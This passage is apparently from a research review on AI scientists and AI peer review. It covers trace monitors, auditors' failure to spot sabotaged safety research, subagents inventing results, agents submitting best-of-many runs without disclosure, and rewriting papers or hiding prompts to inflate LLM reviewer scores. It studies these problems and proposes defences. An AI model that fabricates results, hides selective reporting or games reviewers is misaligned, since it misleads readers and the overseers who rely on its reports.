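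Tamper-evident storage makes later edits visible. However, *SciCheck* (2026) points out that existing systems generally assume every task is fully specified before it runs, which is not how neural-network training works. Such storage also can't reveal an experiment that someone ran elsewhere and never recorded. A record kept by the company that supplies the model or the computers is stronger, because the company can count runs that the author leaves out. An author could still split the work between several companies.

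An agent might also describe its experiments misleadingly in the log. *RIDAR* (2026), a monitor that reads an agent's trace during the research, therefore judges an experiment by the purpose the agent stated at the start rather than by its later description. This prevents an agent from hiding a bad result by relabelling a main experiment as a preliminary check.

Deliberate deception can be hard to find even when records are complete and honest. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research records did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a claim should also survive tests on evidence the agent did not control.

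### Agents that dropped their own claims

Before sharing any results of their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what the agents would do. Seven of the eleven who answered expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, and four expected the agents to misreport or lie about an experiment's success.

The team then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found the opposite tendency. Both agents started with claims that would have been more appealing and dropped them when the evidence went against them.

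One project tested whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent planned to report that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but it dropped this claim when an early test showed no effect. It later compared its method with a rival method on the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. The other project was meant to find a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data is becoming less accurate. A replication seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

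Subagents, which work for the main agent, were less reliable. The team found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work. Without those instructions, some of the false results might have reached the papers.

These two cases show that agents don't always cherry-pick when they have the chance, but they provide very little evidence about how often it happens. If agents cherry-picked in 78% of such projects, two projects would still both be clean about 5% of the time. The rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative result, but counting it as a third clean project lowers the 78% only to 63%.

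The agents' honesty was not obvious from the papers. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". But an agent can make poor choices after seeing its results without hiding any experiments.

The kind of task probably matters too. These agents had an open question and no single number to maximise, so picking the best of many runs would not have helped them much. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the highest score for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice. After the evaluators removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

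## What human and AI reviewers find in a paper

The agent that wrote the personality paper had hidden no experiments, but its grader could not tell that from the manuscript, and most reviewers see little else. Researchers have used two methods to test how much reviewers learn from a manuscript. Some give the same paper to separate reviewers and compare their verdicts. Others plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report.

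### How reliable human reviewers are

In 2014, NeurIPS ran its first experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. According to the figures in *The Review Lottery* (2026), both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, since committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 64 papers. But they agreed more often about rejections than about acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 82% of the time. When one accepted a paper, the other also accepted it 51% of the time, compared with 26% for papers overall. The organisers estimated that about half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the individual reviewer rather than from anything other reviewers also saw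 in the paper.

Individual reviewers agree with each other even less than committees do. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 that had three reviews each. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

Agreement between reviewers is an imperfect test of how well they review, since two reviewers may agree only because they missed the same mistake. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested directly whether reviewers find mistakes, in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and 16% of them noticed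 none.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and only 3.0 in the third, after many had received training.

A reviewer who spots a fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading, so these averages partly understate what reviewers could find. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, which suggests that stopping early was not the main reason the averages were low.

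### Planted errors and AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a similar test on AI reviewers, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first batch of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. Of the eleven systems tested on the subtler errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, at 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

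Pooling helped because different models miss different errors. Running the same model three times found nothing extra. This is a problem for journals that receive papers from AI scientists, since many AI scientists review their own drafts. If one has already fixed everything GPT-5.5 flagged, most of the remaining errors will be ones that a journal also using GPT-5.5 will miss. Different models may also be less independent than Litvak's results suggest. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and found that the AI reviewers agreed with each other too much.

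GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers with 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments probably pointed out real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check how many were wrong. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, so some of their advantage may come from commenting more.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency across 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differs from the text in its second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Each system also reviewed a copy of every paper without the planted errors.

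The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long prompt had 978 lines of instructions.

| | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
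| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models are about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. Knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is therefore of little use without knowing which AI it was and what it was asked to do. Two small models trained on human reviews did worst, finding less than 3% of the errors, though this may be due more to their size than to their training.

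The team's own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Its main strength was checking astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to fetch the papers that an author cites and compare them with the author's claims. Claude Code, which the team also tested, had access to the cited papers but never fetched one.

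The team measured false alarms as the share of each system's reported problems in the clean copies that were clearly false. Excluding the two small models, this share was below 9% for every system in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of nine systems and ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% for the other three, the models listed with the long prompt. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among those made by the better systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

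These rates are reassuring for authors who worry about invented criticisms, but AI models also did most of the judging, and people checked the detection results for only one paper.

A third benchmark tested the reviewing system that AAAI used for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system, which examines a paper in several stages, found 64% of the errors, while a model that wrote its review from a single prompt found 43%. The AAAI system did best on technical correctness (76%) and worst on errors about the significance of the work (45%). The stage that specialises in significance caught 53% of those, but some were left out of the final review.

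All three results are well above the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%. The papers and errors differed, though, so the numbers don't show how much better the AI reviewers are.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers. People who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences. An attentive reviewer could notice this without understanding the science. Teo and colleagues also found that reviewing systems were more likely to detect a contradiction close to the paper's main claim than one in a minor detail. That is the right priority for most purposes, but a small detail, such as which participants the researchers excluded, can determine whether a result is real.

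### Judging an experiment before it runs

A paper can be internally consistent and still describe an experiment that could not have supported its conclusion. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested in *Tampered ML* whether models recognise such experiments from the plan alone. They were interested in automating AI safety research, where an agent often must decide which experiment is worth running without a score to guide it.

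Researchers reconstructed experiment proposals from well-regarded machine-learning papers, then made a copy of each with one flaw added. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. The flawed copy might give one method more tuning than its rival, or change two things at once so that nobody could tell which caused the result. A model was given each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder version. It got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

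Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. This score probably overstates how far the model is from perfect judgement, because the team had removed pairs that were easy for several models, and human experts estimated that 14% of the remaining pairs had no clear flaw.

But reviewers don't usually get a second version of the paper with the flaw removed. When models had to score each proposal separately, all of them did worse. Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed copy only 68.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

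The models often noticed the flaw but then dismissed it. In one case, the flawed proposal stated that some of its training captions leaked information about the answers, and the model preferred it to the original because it disclosed the leak. Other models treated a flawed choice as sound because it was common practice in the field or because the proposal described it in detail. Models did much better when the researchers told them that one of the two proposals contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers also told them what kind. A reviewer that needs this much help will have trouble with a paper whose author gives confident reasons for every choice.

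### Why omissions matter most

None of the AI reviewers in Litvak's test caught the last seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement about preregistration and a sentence saying the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about this missing information, because without it a reader can't rule out p-hacking.

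Seven errors is a small number, and the systems did catch some other omissions. But the gap matters a lot, because the gaming described so far works mainly by leaving things out. An author can omit the other slices of a study, the analyses that found nothing or the weaker training runs without writing a single false sentence.

Most planted-error tests hardly measure whether a reviewer can tell how many analyses an author tried. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that a reader can point to on the page, because those have a clear right answer. A system could find all 357 and still fail to detect analyses that went unreported.

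Noticing that something is missing is also a different skill from noticing an error. Litvak cites the AbsenceBench benchmark, in which models had to identify what had been deleted from a document. They did badly even though they could see both the original and the shortened version. A reviewer sees only the submitted paper and has to know what a complete one would have contained.

A missing statement is good evidence that something was left out only if honest authors normally include the statement. Suppose 30% of papers in a field omit discarded analyses (the numbers here are invented). If 80% of the complete papers and 40% of the incomplete ones state that they report every analysis, then a paper without this statement has a 56% chance of being incomplete. If only 10% of the complete papers and 5% of the incomplete ones include it, the chance is 31%, barely above the original 30%.

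So a journal can help its reviewers by requiring the statement. Authors who want to hide analyses then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing, especially if the journal also asks for the kind of logs that improved the results of Luo and colleagues' auditor.

AI reviewers currently seem to give little weight to whether authors disclose weaknesses. Guo deleted the passages describing limitations or negative results from 21 papers and, as a comparison, deleted the same amount of background text from other copies. Deleting these disclosures lowered the papers' estimated standing by only 1.1 percentile points with two GPT models and 1.4 with Claude Opus 5.5, and both changes could be due to chance. It is good that authors would gain nothing by deleting their caveats, but they would also lose almost nothing, even though the paper would then give readers a more favourable picture than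 the evidence supports.

### The case for AI reviews

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviews comes from King and Worthington, who compared them with the best human reviews they could find. They used 124 drafts that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before the authors send them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

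Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 and former journal editors compared its reviews with the human ones without knowing which were which. The AI reviews won by wide margins. They contained no made-up sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, because an AI judge may simply prefer the way AI models write.

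Earlier comparisons were more mixed. King and Worthington mention two. In one, on 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 heart-medicine manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. In a CMU study, expert scientists judged reviews comment by comment, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best of several human reviewers on 48.6% of papers, so it was probably better than a typical human reviewer.

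AAAI showed that AI reviewing also works at scale. Its system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. The reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. These numbers are too large to dismiss, although people chose whether to respond and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers.

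In the same survey, 49% of committee members agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI was bad at judging how new or important the work was.

These findings are compatible with poor detection of gaming, because a review can be helpful without catching fraud. A review might make 20 comments, 18 of them correct, but fail to ask about 19 discarded analyses. The author can use the 18 correct comments and will probably rate the review highly. An editor who doesn't know about the discarded analyses probably will too. Survey ratings can't reflect a reviewer's failure to notice something that everyone else also missed.

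The setting matters too. rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise rather than focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. The researchers who submitted papers to it wanted honest advice before submitting to a journal, so they had little reason to fool the reviewers. An AI scientist whose developer has rewarded it for favorable reviews has much more reason to do so.

King and Worthington argue convincingly that an author who wants comments on a draft should now ask an AI. But a conference deciding whether to trust a thousand machine-written papers needs a different test, ideally one in which half of the papers hide discarded results and the reviewers have to identify those papers.

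### How stable the scores are

An AI reviewer may give the same paper different scores if asked twice. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, ten times each. As Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

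Voss is too harsh in treating this as a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer, because giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a demanding test. A model that gives a paper its usual score 94% of the time, independently on each run, would pass for only about 54% of papers (0.94¹⁰). For more than nine papers in ten, all the scores also stayed within one point of each other, while human reviewers differ by far more.

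Other models' scores vary more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models each review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of scores for the same paper was about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Gemini, an author could gain a point or more by asking for several reviews and keeping the highest score.

*APRES* (2026) found that a committee of LLM reviewers can be much more consistent than a human committee, although models from different companies sometimes agreed with each other less than random decisions would. Consistency is only useful if the scores also distinguish good papers from bad ones. In Guo's tests, GPT-6 Astra gave 23 of 24 papers a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, so its scores were very consistent but gave an editor almost no basis for choosing between papers.

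An AI reviewer's instructions can affect its verdict more than chance does. Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim of the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* asked four models to review 200 published papers. When they added one sentence telling the models that the authors had already revised the paper once, the share of papers the models accepted rose from 4% to 18% (Torres, 2026, *No. 034*).

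This more than fourfold rise came almost entirely from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which went from accepting 15.5% of the papers to 68.5%. If all four models reviewed every paper, the other three must have accepted almost none before the change and only about 1% on average afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that one model is very easily swayed and that the other three rejected nearly every paper, though a journal had published them all.

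The extra sentence was only partly manipulation. Journals rarely accept a paper before asking for changes, so it is reasonable to be more favourable to a revised version. But the model could not check what the authors had changed, or whether they had changed anything.

Replacing the model with a newer version has the largest effect. Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 while the conference was still considering them, so the decisions could not be in any model's training data. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards accepting 62%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, leaned towards accepting 10%. The share also fell between Google's models, from 68% of 60 papers with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper in either comparison moved from rejection to acceptance.

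Telling the models how strict to be did not solve this. In a smaller test, Guo told both Opus versions to rate about 30% of submissions as acceptable, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The newer model seems to be stricter partly because it finds more to criticise. A typical review by Opus 5.5 listed 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Guo had another model check these against a sample of the papers, and it judged that the text supported 83% of the newer model's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. So most of the extra criticisms were probably fair. But a determined reviewer could find 27 weaknesses in nearly every paper, and the models are not good at deciding which ones matter. Four leading models reviewed 12 award-winning papers without recognising them, and six of the papers got a rejecting score from all four.

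A score from an LLM reviewer means little unless the reader also knows the model version and the prompt. A company promoting its AI scientist can also send the papers to several LLM reviewers, or to several versions of the same one, and report only the scores from whichever rated them highest.

Reviewers' rankings of papers are more reliable than their thresholds for accepting them. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 disagreed about how many papers to accept, but their rankings of a set of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. On another set of 99, the Opus 5.5 ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human, although the difference could be due to chance. A conference could use such a ranking to decide which papers people should read first, but it would still put a paper that reports the best of ten runs above an equally good paper that reports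 the average.

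## Writing that raises review scores

An author can also raise a paper's score by rewriting the text without changing the results. Much of this rewriting is good practice, since a clear paper is easier to judge and conferences ask reviewers to consider clarity. But clearer or more confident wording should not change a reviewer's opinion of the evidence.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) divides a paper into three zones by how much an editor may change. The editor may freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as this adds no unsupported claims. The editor may rephrase the methods and analysis but must keep the facts, and may not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

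An author can obey these rules and still mislead. In one of the team's cases, an AI reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method on only two datasets. The edited version described the two as complementary, and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. The score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10, although the datasets and results had not changed. A better rule is that an edit counts as gaming if it gives readers a more favourable picture of the evidence but not a more accurate one.

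Authors may cross this line by accident. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays when editing them, so an author who asks only for smoother prose should recheck the claims. Hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript is plainly dishonest, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such instructions have appeared in published papers.

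### Rewording the abstract

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a test that changed only the abstract. The team used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote four new versions of the abstract, and an LLM reviewer scored the whole paper with each one. The model's instructions ranged from preserving the exact meaning to presenting the work more assertively, but never allowed invented results.

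The LLM reviewer then reviewed each paper eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the new one. The team counted an attempt as successful if the new scores were significantly higher in a one-sided statistical test. The strongest method succeeded for about 38% of papers. In the successful cases, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

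Those averages leave out the failures. If the other papers' scores did not change on average, the gain across all papers was between 0.3 and 0.5 points. That is still useful to an author near the borderline, since a 5 on this scale is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it.

Scores were easier to raise for papers that the reviewer had first scored below 4, a clear rejection. More than 50% of these papers gained significantly, by at least 1.25 points on average, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Chance may explain a little of this, because a paper with unluckily low scores tends to score higher next time even if unchanged. But averaging eight reviews removes most of the luck, and *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) also reports that papers with low initial scores are the most susceptible.

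The reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, although the experiments were the same. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the old ones, judging by how easily a separate language model could predict their words, so the reviewers were not simply rewarding nicer prose.

The method worked less well on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. It succeeded on four of them with Gemini and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini. One success in 20 is the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up less of what the reviewer reads.

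Rewording an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1. When the team spent about 17 times as much on one paper that had resisted the attack, its score rose by roughly another point. One paper is too few to show how much scores usually rise with extra spending.

The team warns that inflated reviews could push human editors towards acceptance, but no editors took part in the experiment. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that AI reviews affect real decisions, as it found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. To measure the effect of rewording, researchers could give editors the same paper with an AI review of either the original or the reworded version, chosen at random, and compare their decisions.

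### Rewriting the whole paper

Other researchers have tested changes to the whole text. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper once, which cost about $0.25. Yang and colleagues' system went through up to eight rounds, using each new set of reviews to plan the next edits. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, ran ten rounds of cosmetic edits on papers submitted to language-technology conferences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, both increased and decreased one feature of the writing at a time, such as how strongly a paper emphasises its novelty.

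| | Papers | Reviewer models | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | +1.21 on average; 75% of papers gained at least one point |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% rose, 22% fell |
| Li and colleagues, favourable changes | 120 | Five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.16 on average |

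The gains vary a lot. Yang and colleagues probably got the largest because their system responded to the reviewers' comments and kept only the edits that helped. Li and colleagues' rewrites had no such feedback in the main test, and some of them lowered the score. Combining all six favourable changes raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did.

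Review scores also change by chance, so Hatzel and colleagues' figures need a baseline. When the same reviewer scored unedited papers again, 27% rose and 28% fell. Cosmetic editing raised the percentage of rises minus the percentage of falls from about −1 point to +14. The effect is real, but much smaller than one would think from the 36% of papers that improved.

One objection is that rewriting makes papers better. Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments, and that the more substantial edits were mostly interpretations that the results did not support. Some of the 0.45-point increase may therefore come from these unsupported interpretations rather than from style. When Hatzel and colleagues tried a similar prompt without the parts that invited deeper changes, the effect nearly disappeared. They note that the best way to separate improvement from gaming would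 be to have people review both versions, which none of these four studies did.

Better writing is a weaker explanation for Yang and colleagues' results. Edits that changed how a reviewer understood a paper's contribution worked better than polishing sentences or tables. In 16% of the rounds that raised a score, the reviewer's criticisms also became harsher. The reviewer identified the weaknesses more clearly but gave more weight to the newly emphasised strengths.

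### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case with older models. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, with invented data, figures and results. GPT-5 used five strategies, including claiming very large improvements, choosing flattering comparisons and adding impressive-looking statistics. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers, and the team averaged the three models' scores.

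The team set two acceptance thresholds by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. Requiring an average score of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. At the lower threshold of 6.67, a paper had at least an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

The widely quoted 82% is the acceptance rate at the lower threshold for fabricated papers that claimed very large improvements. At the higher threshold, their rate was 67%. Fabricated papers that used the least successful strategy had acceptance rates of 49% and 32% at the same two thresholds, which is still about as good as real submissions.

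Of the three reviewer models, o3 raised integrity concerns most often, flagging 26% to 51% of the papers depending on the strategy. But it still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The other two models flagged fewer than one paper in ten.

Asking for an integrity check did not solve this. On 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the three models detected fabrication with 45% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. At the higher threshold, adding the check to the review prompt also raised the share of papers accepted from 28% to 44%. That share combines real and fabricated papers, so it doesn't show how many more fabricated papers were accepted.

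The closest test on a 2026 model had a different result. In one setting, Hatzel and colleagues let the editing model fabricate evidence, but its edits raised scores less than cosmetic ones did. The model rarely fabricated anything and mostly added detail about methods, which may have introduced contradictions. Because the test only covered edits to existing papers, it does not show how well current reviewers would handle papers invented from scratch.

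Newer reviewers are stricter, as Guo found with the two Claude Opus versions, and would probably accept fewer of the *BadScientist* papers. But stricter reviewers aren't necessarily harder to persuade. When Li and colleagues told their reviewers to be strict, scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but favourable wording still raised them by about as much as before.

### Why more reviewers do not remove a shared bias

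Averaging several reviews seems like an obvious remedy, and Jiang and colleagues worked out how much it helps. Suppose M reviewers each score a paper on a scale from a to b, with variance σ² from one review to the next. Let γ be the distance between the acceptance threshold and the score that such reviewers would give the paper on average. If their errors are independent, the chance that the panel's average falls on the wrong side of the threshold is at most

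exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

On a scale from 1 to 10, with γ = 1 and σ = 1, the limit for M reviewers is exp(−M/8). That is 69% for three reviewers and 2.4% for 30, so a panel of 30 removes nearly all of the noise.

But "wrong" here means different from what the reviewers would decide on average, not from what the paper deserves. Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 3, its presentation leads reviewers to give it an 8 on average, and the threshold is 7. Then γ is again 1, and by the same formula 30 reviewers will accept the paper at least 97.6% of the time, with a larger panel even more likely to make this mistake.

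If all reviewers share a bias β, the expected squared error of their average is

β² + σ²/M.

In the example, β is 5 and σ is 1. The expected squared error is 26 with one reviewer and about 25.03 with 30. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers in the same study agreed with one another about as weakly, with a correlation of only about 0.14. If AI reviewers measured the same quality as people but with less noise, their correlation with human scores should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The lower actual figure suggests that AI reviewers also agree on something that doesn't affect human scores. With only 60 papers, though, the gap could be due to chance.

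### Improving an AI scientist against a reviewer's score

A developer who wants a better AI scientist may optimize it for an LLM reviewer's score. The first version of The AI Scientist already used review scores when generating its next round of ideas. The simplest way to use such scores is to generate several papers and keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal to the reviewer, where appeal means anything that raises the score without improving the science. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of ten papers will score about 2.2 points (1.54 × √2) above average. On average, half of that lead comes from quality and half from appeal, so choosing by score does find better papers, but the chosen paper's quality is only about 1.1 points above average.

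The balance between quality and appeal gets worse when the system can revise its papers, because improving quality may take new experiments, while rewriting a paper to make it more appealing costs a few cents. The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran an ordinary agent for comparison that repeatedly revised papers without being told to game the reviewer. It raised scores by 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half the gain from their dedicated system on the same papers.

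There seems to be a limit to how much rewriting can raise a paper's score. Yang and colleagues found that scores stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments. Li and colleagues found that gains shrank after the second rewrite.

These experiments changed only the papers. Training the agent itself on reviewer scores could have a larger effect, because it could learn to choose topics and experiments that reviewers like. It might also learn to do better science. Researchers could test both conjectures by training two copies of an agent, one on reviewer scores and the other on whether its results hold up on new data. People would then compare the papers without knowing which copy wrote each one.

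Language models may have an advantage with AI reviewers even before such training. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers scored papers by LLMs above matched papers by people. Thirteen trained annotators who did not know who had written the papers preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM paper 33.3%.

Some developers are trying to build better training targets. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes agents trained to write reviews and to answer them, with a reward that depends on whether their arguments have a factual basis. This should discourage empty praise, but the agents can still select which true facts to mention.

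### Defences

Using reviewers from different companies makes gaming only somewhat harder. When the abstract-rewording team tested its abstracts on models and prompts it had not used to write them, fewer papers' scores rose, but those that did rose by about as much. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites raised scores from both OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the gains tended to be larger with the OpenAI reviewers, which shared a developer with the rewriting models. A mixed panel is probably most useful if an editor investigates disagreements, since averaging the scores would hide the one that the rewriting failed to raise.

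Another option is to change what reviewers read, so that they judge claims and evidence separately from the prose. Giving presentation its own score is not enough, because reviewers in the experiment on abstracts did that and still raised their scores for soundness. A journal could, for example, extract the main claims, methods and result tables, and have one reviewer judge those without seeing the abstract or discussion. Or it could rewrite every submission in the same plain style and check whether the score falls. Neither method would catch invented data, and both depend on accurate extraction or rewriting.

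Jiang and colleagues propose that a paper with an integrity flag should need a senior reviewer's approval before acceptance. This would stop models from raising a serious concern and then recommending the paper anyway. However, the rule depends on accurate flags, and in the team's most accurate setup, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If 5% of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, it would flag about 41 fabricated papers and about 427 real ones. A flag should therefore lead to a request for code and logs rather than automatic rejection.

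*Style over Substance?* cites several studies in which language proficiency and writing style influenced human reviews too. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers still offer some protection because their biases differ, so a trick that works on one may not work on another. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by showing the rewritten papers to people.

The protection also weakens if people read the AI's verdict first. The reworded abstracts made an AI reviewer's scores more consistent as well as higher, so an editor who asked for several AI reviews would have more reason to trust the scores. Human reviewers should record their judgement before they see the AI's. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS is testing part of this in 2026 by randomly assigning reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers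 then assess the reviews without knowing which group produced them.

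## Running the work again

A journal that does not trust its reviewers can have part of the research done again, because better wording can raise the score a reviewer gives without changing what a program prints when someone else runs it.

Reproduction means re-running the original code on the original data to check the reported numbers. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or an independent implementation. A p-hacked result will reproduce because the search that found it is not in the script. In the tutoring example, the researcher's script compares the maths marks of girls who attended regularly, and it will print p = 0.03 every time anyone runs it. If someone repeats that comparison on new pupils and tutoring has no effect, the result will be significant in the same direction only 2.5% of the time.

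| | Re-running the original code | New data or an independent implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Exposes them, unless the author also invented a dataset | Usually exposes them |
| P-hacked analysis | Does not expose it | Usually weakens or removes the effect |
| Best of many training runs | Does not expose it if the code fixes the random seed | New seeds bring the score back towards the average |
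| Coding error | Often repeats the error | Exposes it if the new code is correct |
| One study split into several papers | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |
| Conclusion that overstates the results | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |

Robustness checks can show that a result depends on an unusual choice in the analysis, but not that it was a fluke of one sample.

### How often human findings replicate

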